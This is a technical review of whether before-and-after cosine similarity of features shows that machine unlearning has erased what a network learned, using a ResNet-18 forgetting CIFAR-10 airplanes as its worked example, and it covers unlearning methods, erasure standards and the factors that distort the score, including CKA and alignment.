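# Feature cosine similarity before and after machine unlearning as evidence of erasure

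## Machine unlearning, learned features and what erasure means

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained neural network. Much of the early work responded to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) argued in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* that deleting the stored records does not satisfy the regulation, because an attacker can still extract information about them from the trained network. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, list other kinds of data that people may want to remove: out-of-date examples, outliers, poisoned samples, wrong labels and data that carries harmful biases.

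Retraining a network from scratch without the unwanted data certainly removes that data's influence. For large networks, this takes too much computation to repeat at every request, so researchers have devised methods that adjust the existing network to get roughly the same result with less computation. Anyone who uses such a method then has to check whether it worked. One check is to run the same inputs through the network before and after the adjustment and measure the cosine similarity of the internal activations, which is how closely the two activation vectors point in the same direction. People who use this check treat a low value as a sign that learned features are gone.

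### A classifier that must forget airplanes

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it forget airplanes. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 5,000 training pictures per class. The 5,000 airplane pictures are the forget set, and the other 45,000 training pictures are the retain set.

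The comparison involves three networks. The original network learned from all 50,000 pictures and classified 98.65% of the forget set correctly. The unlearned network is the original after an unlearning method has changed its weights. The retrained network learned from the retain set alone, and it got 0.00% of the airplanes right because its training never rewarded the answer "airplane". Retraining produces a slightly different network each time, since the starting weights and the order of the pictures are random, so Yong and colleagues trained ten and treated them as a population.

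Each of these networks consists of a feature extractor h and a prediction head g. The extractor, which includes every layer up to the penultimate one, turns a picture x into a vector of activations h(x), called the picture's representation. The head turns that vector into ten class scores, so the whole network computes f(x) = g(h(x)). The head is usually linear, so the score for class k is w_k · h(x) + b_k, where w_k is the weight vector and b_k the constant for that class.

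Researchers examine activations because a network can stop answering "airplane" through a change to the head alone. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) showed this on CIFAR-10 in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* by letting an unlearning method update only the head. Accuracy fell to zero on the forgotten class and stayed at 93.39% on the others, although the feature extractor's weights had not changed. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) had reached a similar conclusion at larger scale, with 100 or more of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes to forget. They found that current methods either badly damaged the representations or did little more than modify the classifier.

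Class unlearning removes a whole category, such as airplanes, while record unlearning removes individual examples and keeps their category. Kurmanji and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, once with every training picture of a class as the forget set and once with only 100 of them. Success means different things in the two settings. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), a network retrained without a random 1% of CIFAR-10 misclassified 5.85% of the removed pictures, slightly less than its error on test pictures. It could classify most of them because it had learned what cats and trucks look like from the remaining 99%. An unlearned network that failed on all the removed pictures would be less like the retrained network than one that still classified most of them correctly.

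### The methods

*Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the two simplest methods, which both act directly on the forget set. Gradient ascent trains the network to increase its error on the forget set. The random-label method trains normally but gives the forget set randomly assigned labels. Fine-tuning instead continues training on only the retain set and relies on the network forgetting what it is no longer trained on. NegGrad+, which Kurmanji and colleagues proposed as a stronger baseline, combines normal training on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set.

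Two other methods use a teacher, a frozen network whose outputs guide training. SCRUB, also from Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original network to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. Bad Teacher trains the copy to match the outputs of an incompetent network on the forget set. *RULER* (2026) tested a version in which that network has random weights.

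The remaining methods choose what to change inside the network. *SalUn* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that applies random labels but updates only the weights to which the forget set is most sensitive. It is doubtful how much this selection adds. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compared it with a random selection of equal size and found no distinguishable difference in what the representations still held. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) introduced Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*. SSD involves no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set. Amnesiac unlearning, as Graves and colleagues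 defined it, logs every weight update during the original training and later subtracts those that came from batches containing forget-set data.

The name "Amnesiac" can refer to either of two methods that Graves and colleagues proposed in the same paper, one based on subtraction and the other on random labels. Foster and colleagues use it for the random-label method. Yong and colleagues probably do too, because they list a learning rate and a number of training epochs (passes through the data) as its settings, and these suit relabelling better than subtraction.

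### What "feature" refers to

Papers on unlearning use the word "feature" for at least three different things, often without saying which.

In the simplest sense, a feature is the whole activation vector h(x). Gao and colleagues use "feature vector" this way, and the cosine similarity compares each image's vector before unlearning with its vector after.

In other work, a feature is a direction in the space of activations. For a unit vector v, v · h(x) measures how strongly a picture x activates that direction, which might track wings or an expanse of sky. Several directions together span a subspace. One method in Gao and colleagues' comparison uses this definition. It finds the subspace that the forgotten class occupies and projects the representations onto its orthogonal complement. A vector can turn a long way while its component along one such direction stays the same.

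In the third use, a feature is a pattern of responses across many inputs. If X is a matrix whose rows are the network's representations of n pictures, the n-by-n matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair, which indicates how similarly the network represents them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score that Yong and colleagues rely on, compares two networks through these matrices. The airplane feature in this sense is the pattern in which airplanes resemble one another and differ from ships and birds inside the network, which can't be seen from any single picture's vector.

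When people say a network has lost its airplane features, they usually mean it has lost a direction or a pattern, whereas cosine similarity compares whole feature vectors.

### Three standards of erasure

Even with the meaning of "feature" settled, there remains the matter of when one counts as erased.

A first standard for erasure is that nobody can recover the information from the representation. In practice, researchers test this with a particular predictor, most often a linear probe (a new linear classifier trained on the frozen representations), and the result holds only for that predictor. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for erasing concepts from representations may guarantee erasure against only one class of predictors, such as linear classifiers.

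Under another standard, the unlearned network must match one that never trained on the data. This is usually formalized using differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one record can affect a result. Let R be any set of possible network weights. The probability that retraining ends in R may be at most e^ε times the probability that unlearning ends there, plus δ, and the same must hold with retraining and unlearning swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are indistinguishable. Yong and colleagues apply the idea to activations. They require the unlearned network's representations to be distributed like those of retrained networks, and the shift from the original network to resemble the shift that retraining produces, on both the forget set and the retain set. Kurmanji and colleagues cite two objections to the standard. One is a theoretical result that training on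 two datasets with no examples in common can yield arbitrarily similar weights, so reaching the right weights does not prove that unlearning took place. The other is that retraining under different settings gives different networks, so a sound method may be penalized for not matching one of them.

The third standard is that the old behaviour should be no easier to bring back than it would be to teach to a retrained network. The test is relearning, which means training the unlearned network briefly on a few of the forgotten examples. Yong and colleagues trained on five airplane pictures and counted the epochs until the network recognised 90% of test airplanes.

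Their results on the airplane case allow a comparison of all three standards. Each unlearned network below had a forget accuracy of 0.00%.

| Network | Airplanes a linear probe recovers | CKA with retrained networks, on airplanes | Epochs until airplanes return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20% | 0.580 | not applicable |
| Retrained | 45.14% | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| SCRUB | 46.02% | 0.517 | 4–5 |
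| SSD | 70.24% | 0.603 | 25–35 |
| Amnesiac | 74.68% | 0.087 | never, in 3 runs |

The networks in the retrained row satisfy the matching standard by construction, but a probe still recovers 45% of the airplanes from them, where blind guessing among ten classes would get 10%. Gao and colleagues found 77.35% in their own retrained CIFAR-10 networks. The gap between the two figures shows how much such numbers depend on the probe and the training recipe. Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks also began from weights pretrained on the related CIFAR-100 dataset, which may have supplied some useful structure. Gao and colleagues attribute the readability to transfer, since whatever a network learns in order to tell birds from ships also helps to set airplanes apart. Taken literally, the requirement that nobody can read the class would therefore rule out the retrained network, which most researchers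 treat as ideal.

It seems more reasonable to require that a probe find airplanes no more easily than in a retrained network. SCRUB comes within a point of that. But its CKA is well below 0.800, and it recognised airplanes again within five epochs, although by then the network got every retained class wrong, so the speed is hard to interpret. With Amnesiac, a probe still finds three quarters of the airplanes, and the representations resemble a retrained network's far less than the original's did, but training on five pictures did not restore the behaviour within the limit Yong and colleagues set. SSD does poorly on every measure. Because SCRUB and Amnesiac do well on different measures, a claim of erasure means little unless it states which standard it uses.

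### Removing data and removing an ability

The right standard depends partly on the purpose of the unlearning, and the literature has long conflated two purposes. Triantafillou and colleagues call them untraining and unlearning. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, and its target is a network trained on everything else. Unlearning removes the concept or behaviour that those examples represent, and its target is a network that never trained on any instance of it, including instances outside the forget set. The formal definition with ε and δ describes untraining, although it is usually called a definition of unlearning. In *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) similarly complain that one label now covers data deletion, refusals, suppressed outputs and edited facts.

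In the airplane case the two aims coincide, because the forget set contains every airplane in the training data. If it contained only 100 of the 5,000 airplanes, a network retrained without those 100 would still recognize airplanes very well and would classify most of the 100 correctly. That is the right result for untraining but a failure for unlearning.

How much untraining should change a network depends on how far the network had memorised the examples. Triantafillou and colleagues measure memorisation as the probability that a network predicts an example's label after training on it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. A cat labelled "chair" scores high, since no network would call it a chair unless it had seen that label. A typical airplane scores close to zero. They point out that if the forget set holds only typical examples, the best untraining method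 leaves the network unchanged. The cosine similarity between features before and after untraining should then stay near 1, and a large drop would count against the method.

Unlearning in this sense also requires that the ability come from an identifiable set of training examples. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities such as edge detection, which a network can learn from almost any picture. Much of what the original network used to recognise airplanes is presumably of this kind, and a network trained without airplanes would have it too.

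### The inference under test

To measure feature cosine similarity, researchers run the airplane pictures through the original and unlearned networks, compare the two representations of each picture, and average the results. If the unlearning method changed only the head, the representations are identical and the score is exactly 1. A score well below 1 shows that the feature extractor now responds differently to airplanes, which forget accuracy cannot reveal. But as Yong and colleagues note, comparison with the original network measures how much a network has changed, and only comparison with retrained networks can show whether the change is the one that forgetting would bring. Much of the appeal of the before-and-after cosine is that it needs no retrained network, probe or relearning. However, using it as evidence of erasure requires a further inference, that the features were removed because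 the representations of the forget set changed.

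## How the cosine score is computed and what distorts it

The before-and-after cosine score is an average of one cosine per input. Several choices in the calculation can change the result a great deal, and some properties of trained networks raise or lower it whether or not unlearning erased anything.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose the inputs. These should include more than the forget set, whose score means little alone because the unlearning method may have changed the network's response to every input. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a study of language models, therefore repeats its measurements on the retain set and on unrelated data to separate targeted unlearning from general damage. In the airplane case, the inputs would be the 5,000 airplane pictures, a sample of the other training pictures, and test pictures of both kinds. In record unlearning, the best comparison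 is with unseen pictures of the same category. If the features of 100 forgotten cat pictures changed direction no more than those of 100 cat pictures that neither network trained on, the method did nothing specific to the forgotten ones.

The researcher then picks a layer and runs each picture through both networks with identical preprocessing, no random cropping and no dropout (the random silencing of units during training). Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages that the network stores during training. If the unlearning method updates those averages, the representations change even if every weight stays frozen.

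Write h_o(x) and h_u(x) for the representations of picture x in the original and the unlearned network. The score for that picture is

s(x) = h_o(x) · h_u(x) / (‖h_o(x)‖ ‖h_u(x)‖),

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. It equals 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The last step is to average s(x) over each set of inputs.

*RULER* applies this formula to the same record in two networks, usually an unlearned one and a retrained one, and gives three reasons for preferring cosine. Cosine can be computed for each record, whereas CKA summarises a whole set, and this matters when an erasure request covers only a few records. Cosine also does not depend on the length of the vectors, which makes datasets easier to compare, and it gives a single number that suits a statistical test.

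A cosine just below 1 can still mean a noticeable change in direction. A turn of 10 degrees gives 0.985, 26 degrees gives 0.90 and 60 degrees gives 0.50. Two random directions in a space of 512 coordinates are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about 0.04 of zero. But activations in a trained network do not spread evenly over all directions, so zero is rarely the right benchmark for "unrelated" features.

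### Layer and pooling

*RULER* measures at the penultimate layer because earlier layers hold lower-level features that many records share, while the output layer compresses everything into class scores. The choice of layer can decide the result, because a layer that comes before every weight the method changed has a score of exactly 1. Kim and colleagues found that methods commonly modify mainly the last layer. Such a method leaves the early layers with high scores even if it altered the predictions completely. Measuring at several depths shows where the change begins. *Erase at the Core* (2026) takes a similar approach with a different measure, computed from the last three blocks of the final stage of ResNet-50.

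Computing the cosine for a convolutional layer also requires a rule for turning its output into one vector. In the usual adaptation of ResNet-18 to CIFAR-10, the last stage produces 512 channels, each on a 4-by-4 grid of positions. Global average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, which leaves 512 numbers, and *RULER* uses the representation after this step. For a clinical language model, *RULER* uses the output at a summary token placed at the start of the text. Keeping all 8,192 numbers of the convolutional output would make the cosine depend on position. For example, if a channel's output at two neighbouring positions is (1,0) before unlearning and (0,1) afterwards, the unpooled cosine is 0, but pooling gives 0.5 both times and hides the change.

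### Activation distance

Many unlearning papers report an "activation distance", which is usually a different kind of measurement from feature cosine similarity. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA*, define it as the mean Euclidean distance between the prediction probabilities of the unlearned and retrained networks. *RULER* warns that the name is misleading because the measure compares outputs. For hidden layers, Qin and colleagues use "feature distance", which sums absolute differences over the chosen layers. They compute it between the unlearned network and either the original or the retrained one. The before-and-after cosine is closest to the comparison with the original network, but it uses angles instead of differences.

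Two unlearning methods can have the same activation distance but very different feature distances, so a small activation distance is not evidence of a high before-and-after cosine. When Qin and colleagues removed individual CIFAR-10 records from a ResNet-18, plain gradient ascent and SCRUB both had an activation distance of 0.08 on the forget set. But SCRUB had moved the hidden layers about four times as far from the original network, with a feature distance of 0.78 compared with 0.19 for gradient ascent.

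### The shared mean

Suppose a picture's representation is (3,1,0) in the original network and (3,0,1) in the unlearned one. The dot product is 9 and each vector has length √10, so the cosine is 0.9. Now suppose the first coordinate is close to 3 for every picture, so it doesn't help distinguish one picture from another. Subtracting the common part (3,0,0) leaves (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), whose cosine is 0. The shared coordinate keeps the raw score at 0.9 even though everything specific to this picture has changed.

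In most image classifiers, rectification gives the feature vectors a common part that raises their cosine similarity. The units set negative values to zero, so every coordinate of the penultimate representation is zero or positive and the cosine cannot fall below 0. The size of this effect can be calculated for two vectors whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with negative draws set to zero. Each coordinate has mean 1/√(2π) and mean square 1/2. With many coordinates, the cosine approaches the squared mean divided by the mean square, which is (1/(2π))/(1/2) = 1/π, so two unrelated representations would score about 0.32.

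Average pooling raises the cosine further because it shrinks the scatter around the mean without changing the mean. If each coordinate is the average of 16 such draws, one for each position in a 4-by-4 grid, the cosine of two unrelated vectors rises to 0.88. Neighbouring positions in a real picture are correlated, so the true increase is probably smaller.

The best-known measurements of this crowding come from language models. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that in almost every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, the representations of all words lay in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, and almost 1 in the last layer. Different pictures can also have very similar features. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows a picture of a ship from the forget set whose nearest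 neighbour in the retain set has a cosine similarity of 0.998 to it, although that pair is an extreme case by construction.

In Ethayarajh's example, if randomly chosen pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.99, then a cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of the same word means that those occurrences are unusually different. Ethayarajh proposes correcting for this by computing the average cosine of random pairs in each layer and subtracting it from that layer's scores.

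The baseline for the before-and-after cosine compares the original network's representation of one picture with the unlearned network's representation of a different picture. If same-picture pairs average 0.96 and mismatched pairs average 0.95, very little of what distinguished one picture from another still points in the same direction. If mismatched pairs average 0.20, a same-picture average of 0.96 indicates that the representations hardly moved.

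The right baseline may depend on how common the input's category is in the training data. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine over BERT's representations understates the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements, and traced the effect to how often the words occurred in the training data. If image classifiers behave similarly, a baseline from common categories would be wrong for a rare one, so it is safer to use baseline categories that are about as frequent as the one being tested.

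### A few large coordinates

The cosine of u and v is a sum over coordinates, where coordinate i contributes u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed these contributions for random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia, in four language models with 768 coordinates per layer. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for about 97% of the average cosine. In two layers of another model, XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99% or more. In two older models that give each word one fixed vector, the largest share for any coordinate was only about 11%.

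In their figures for XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of the large coordinate is 32,400, and the squares of the others sum to about 460, so that one coordinate could dominate a before-and-after score. If unlearning left it alone and replaced the other 767 with unrelated values, the cosine would still be about 0.99. If unlearning instead set the large coordinate to zero and kept the others, the cosine would drop to about 0.12.

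The second case would look like extensive erasure, even though the network might behave almost as before. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed these predictions. Those coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which have little to do with anything a person would ask a model to forget.

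These results concern language models, and convolutional classifiers may not have such extreme coordinates. Anyone who has the representations can easily check by computing each coordinate's contribution. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, proposes a single-number check, the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate. If the variance were spread evenly across 768 coordinates, that share would be 0.0013.

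Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures, including cosine, on 19 text encoders. On the ten encoders where the share was below 0.01, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with labelled sentence similarity by 0.001. On the other nine, the improvement was 0.055, but it nearly vanished once Parupudi removed the dominant directions. These results partly support using cosine in well-spread spaces. However, they rely on labels for which sentences are alike, and no one has labels for how far a representation should turn after unlearning.

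### Arbitrary scales

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the cosine depends on the scale of each coordinate, which training may leave undetermined.

They work with a simple recommender system. X is a table with a row for each of n users and a column for each of p items, and the model approximates it by XABᵀ, where A and B each have p rows and k columns. A row of B represents an item, a row of XA represents a user, and their dot product is the predicted interest of that user in that item. One common way to train the model is to minimise

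‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

in which the first term is the prediction error and the second discourages large values. A and B appear here only through their product. One can therefore multiply a column of A by any non-zero number and divide the matching column of B by the same number, and neither the product, the predictions nor the training loss will change. But the item vectors are now longer along some axes and shorter along others, so the angles between them are different.

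When k = p, the optimal product has the form VSVᵀ, where S is diagonal and V is a square matrix whose rows are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Putting all of S into A leaves B = V, so the cosine between any two different items is 0. Putting S into B instead gives item similarities that are generally not zero, yet both versions make the same recommendations. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with k = 50, and the item similarities looked very different under three permitted scalings.

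If training penalises ‖XA‖² and ‖B‖² separately, as weight decay does, this fixes the scales and makes the solution unique up to rotation. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting similarities are the best ones. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers may be regularised differently, which implies different scalings.

Their argument compares two items in one model, but it also applies to the before-and-after cosine, which compares one picture in two networks. The head computes w_k · h(x) + b_k for each class k, so tripling one coordinate of h and dividing the matching weights by three leaves every class score unchanged. A rectified unit allows this rescaling exactly, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

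Suppose that unlearning moves an image's representation from (1,1) to (1,0). The cosine between the two is 0.71. An equivalent pair of networks, one original and one unlearned, could have a first coordinate three times as large. The representation would then move from (3,1) to (3,0), and the cosine would be 0.95. If the second coordinate were three times as large instead, the representation would move from (1,3) to (1,0), and the cosine would be 0.32. The three original networks produce the same class scores as one another, and so do the three unlearned networks, so their predictions can't be used to decide which cosine is right.

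An unlearned network starts with the original network's scales, and a small step of plain gradient descent has no component along a rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged. This limits differences in scale between the two networks, although weight decay and adaptive optimisers such as Adam can still cause drift. The problem remains in the example just given, where the score depends on the scaling even though both networks share it.

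Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the problem is how people train the vectors, not the cosine itself. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, rescaling a coordinate generally breaks that condition, so the freedom to rescale disappears. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because training has already produced a particular scaling. The two papers disagree less than Bouhsine's title suggests, since Steck and colleagues had already recommended training for cosine similarity directly.

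The defence works for models that normalise their vectors inside the training loss, as many face-recognition and image–text models do. Bouhsine concedes that the problem remains in deep networks where batch normalisation, dropout and weight decay all affect the scales. Most of the unlearning experiments use ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which are networks of this kind.

### Length and averaging

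Multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change its cosine with another vector. If unlearning shrank every airplane's representation to a tenth of its length, the score would be exactly 1, although the head would receive a much weaker signal and assign its probabilities more evenly. If a representation shrank to zero, the cosine would be undefined, and common software would return 0. Reporting the ratio of the lengths before and after unlearning alongside the cosine is enough to reveal the shrinkage.

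A mean cosine can also hide large changes in a few pictures. A mean of 0.97 over 5,000 airplanes might come from every picture scoring 0.97, or from 4,850 pictures whose feature vectors did not move and 150 whose vectors turned by a right angle. The second pattern would be more interesting if the 150 were odd pictures that the network had memorised. Averaging each network's vectors first and computing one cosine between the two means is worse, because movements in opposite directions cancel out.

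*RULER* shows how much the choice of summary statistic matters. It measures the similarity between the unlearned and retrained networks, then subtracts the typical similarity on the retain set from the mean similarity on the forget set. When the retain set's median was used as the typical value, the difference was negative and statistically significant in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size. With the mean, only three stayed significant and five changed sign, because a tail of poorly matched retain records pulled the mean down. The effects were tiny, around 0.001 in most cases, so a histogram or a few percentiles would be more informative than either summary.

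### Neural collapse

As training error approaches zero, the penultimate layer of a classifier tends towards a regular arrangement called neural collapse. Gao and colleagues describe four properties. The representations within a class bunch tightly around the class mean. The class means, measured from their overall mean, are separated by equal angles that are as large as possible. Each class's weight vector in the head points along that class's centred mean. Finally, the head in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean. Their original CIFAR-10 networks fit the last property closely. Choosing the nearest mean was correct for 93.99% of the class they later removed and 94.00% of the others, against 93.98% for the head on both.

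If all 5,000 airplane pictures have nearly the same feature vector, their 5,000 before-and-after cosines all measure nearly the same thing, how far the mean airplane vector turned. An error bar that treats the pictures as independent would be far too narrow.

The difficulty is greater in record unlearning. The features of one hundred forgotten cat images lie near the cat mean in the original network, and they will stay there after unlearning if the network still classifies the images as cats and the mean has not moved. The cosine score will then be close to 1 whether or not the method removed what the network had learned from those particular images. Any trace of that learning would be in the features' small deviations from the mean, which contribute almost nothing to the cosine.

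Neural collapse also determines how low a score to expect when a class moves. With ten classes, the centred class means have a cosine of −1/9 with one another, but the uncentred means all include the overall mean, which changes their cosine. If the overall mean is perpendicular to the centred class means and as long as each of them, two uncentred class means have a cosine of 0.44. If it is twice as long, their cosine is 0.78. An unlearning method that moved the features of every airplane to the original network's bird mean would therefore score 0.44 in the first network and 0.78 in the second, even though the class moved completely in both.

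### Centring, standardising and whitening

Researchers can transform the representations before computing the cosine to deal with some of these distortions. Each transformation changes what the score measures.

Centring subtracts a mean vector from every representation. The score then measures whether a picture still differs from the average in the same direction, which is closer to what people mean by a feature. Depending on the mean used, centring may hide movement of the average itself. Suppose unlearning adds the same vector to the representation of every airplane. If the researcher subtracts each network's own airplane mean, the centred score is exactly 1, even if the shift moved the whole class into the region occupied by birds. Subtracting one fixed mean from both networks, such as the original network's mean over the retain set, keeps the shift visible. Centring can also exaggerate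 small changes in pictures close to the mean, because their centred vectors are short. If a centred vector moves from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1), the score is 0 although the representation has hardly moved.

Centring may remove components that matter to the head. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) consider an unlearned and a retrained network whose outputs agree exactly, then train each network's head for a single step on the same example. They prove that the resulting disagreement, summed over examples and adjusted for step size, equals the squared difference between the two networks' uncentred matrices of inner products. The squared difference between the centred matrices is only a lower bound on this disagreement. They point out that two networks can therefore look alike after centring and still diverge because of the components it removed.

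Standardising subtracts the mean and also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so a coordinate with a wide range has no more influence than one with a narrow range. This removes the arbitrary scales that Steck and colleagues describe. Tripling a coordinate triples its standard deviation, so after standardising, the three cosines of 0.32, 0.71 and 0.95 become the same value. The standard deviations should come from the original network and be used for both networks, because separate ones would hide any shrinkage in a coordinate's range.

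Of the corrections Timkey and van Schijndel tried, standardising produced the scores that agreed best with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also varied widely from word to word. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often by less than standardising. However, human ratings are the wrong test for unlearning. Standardising gives units that barely respond to anything the same influence as units the head relies on. A low standardised score may therefore reflect changes that have no bearing on airplanes.

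Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so that the representations vary equally in every direction. The score then measures whether a picture has kept its position relative to all the variation in the layer, including variation too small to affect the raw cosine. The centred means of ten classes span only 9 of 512 directions. In a classifier close to neural collapse, the other 503 hold only the small scatter within classes, but whitening enlarges it to about 98% of the total variance. A whitened score would mostly describe how the scatter changed and only slightly whether airplanes moved. That might suit record unlearning, where any trace is likely to be in the scatter, but it suits class unlearning badly.

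Timkey and van Schijndel also tested a milder correction that subtracts the mean and deletes only the few directions with the most variance. In language models, those directions often reflect punctuation and position. But in a collapsed classifier they separate the classes, so deleting them would discard what class unlearning is supposed to change.

Whitening also needs a lot of data. A hundred forgotten records vary in at most 99 directions, so the estimates for 512 coordinates have to come from the retain set or another large sample. If the researcher whitens each network separately, the two sets of axes may be rotated relative to each other, and the cosine between the networks' features will fall for that reason alone.

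## Rotation, random seeds and alternatives to cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares two networks' feature vectors coordinate by coordinate, which makes sense only if each coordinate has the same role in both networks. Training gives hidden units no fixed order, so two networks can compute the same function with their units arranged differently.

Swapping two units in a network's penultimate layer, along with the weights attached to them, can change a picture's representation without changing any output. For example, in a layer with two units, a picture might have the representation (3,1) and the head's weight vector for "airplane" might be (2,−1), so the airplane score is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. After the swap, the representation is (1,3), the weight vector is (−1,2), and the score is still −1·1 + 2·3 = 5. However, the cosine between the two representations is 6/10 = 0.6, and for a picture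 that activates only one of the units, it is 0.

A linear head can also undo a rotation, because rotating the representations and the weight vectors together preserves every dot product. A rectified layer cannot rotate freely, since most rotations would produce negative activations. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity measure should still ignore rotations. If the random starting weights favour no direction, applying a fixed rotation to a layer's activations does not change the distribution of training runs, so the random seed arbitrarily determines the orientation a network ends up with.

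### Which networks share coordinates

An unlearned network starts from the original's weights, so each unit begins with its old role, and most methods do not train long enough to change many of these roles. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) trained their original networks on CIFAR-100 for 50 epochs at a base learning rate of 0.0001, and ran NegGrad+ for 20 epochs at a fifth of that rate. However, their SalUn runs on one architecture used twice the original rate. It is less safe to assume that the coordinates still correspond when the method is more aggressive.

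The units of a network retrained from a new random seed don't correspond one-to-one with those of the original, so a low cosine between the two networks' features may reflect only a different arrangement of units. In a rectified layer, the shared mean will still keep the score above zero.

One remedy is to retrain from the same starting weights. *RULER* pairs its networks by seed for this reason, and Zhao and colleagues start theirs from the same pretrained network. Sharing starting weights probably works best with a pretrained network, because many of its units already have a role before training on the new dataset begins. With random starting weights, units acquire their roles during training. Leaving out the forget set changes the batches from the first epoch, so the same feature may end up in different units in the two networks.

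### Aligning the networks first

The other remedy is to find the rotation that best matches one network to the other and compare them afterwards. Let X and Y be matrices whose rows are the two networks' representations of the same n pictures. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with reflections or reordered coordinates) that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which gives Q = UVᵀ. The squared distance that remains is

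‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(sum of the singular values of XᵀY).

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes aligned cosine similarity, which researchers first used to track how word vectors change over time. This measure applies Q to the first network's representations and then takes the cosine for each record. In the two-unit example, Q would swap the coordinates back and the cosine would be 1.

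The aligned cosine depends heavily on which pictures are used to fit Q. With a single picture, some rotation always lines up the two vectors, so the aligned cosine is 1 whatever unlearning did. With airplanes alone, the fit could undo the change that unlearning made. If the method applied the same 90-degree rotation to every airplane's vector, Q would reverse it. It is better to fit Q on the retain set and then apply it to the forget set. This is less reliable in classifiers close to neural collapse, because the means of the nine retained classes span at most nine of the 512 dimensions. Only the small scatter around those means determines Q in the remaining dimensions, where part of the airplane representation may lie.

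### CKA and SVCCA

Centred kernel alignment avoids the need for matching coordinates by comparing pairs of pictures within each network. After subtracting each column's mean from X and Y, linear CKA is

CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Linear CKA equals the cosine between the n-by-n inner-product matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, treated as long vectors. Rotating all of a network's representations does not change its inner-product matrix, so CKA stays the same.

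Suppose the original network represents four pictures, A to D, as (2,0), (−2,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and another network has the same two units swapped. The cosine between the two networks' features is then 0 for every picture. To compute CKA, let X and Y be the matrices of original and swapped features, with one row per picture. XᵀX has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and YᵀY has 2 and 8, so both have norm √68. YᵀX has 8 and 2 off the diagonal, so its squared norm is 68. CKA is therefore 68/(√68·√68) = 1, which is correct because the two networks are equivalent.

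Now suppose unlearning sets the second unit to zero instead. A and B don't move, but C and D both move to (0,0), so the network can no longer separate them. CKA is 64/(√68·8), or 0.97.

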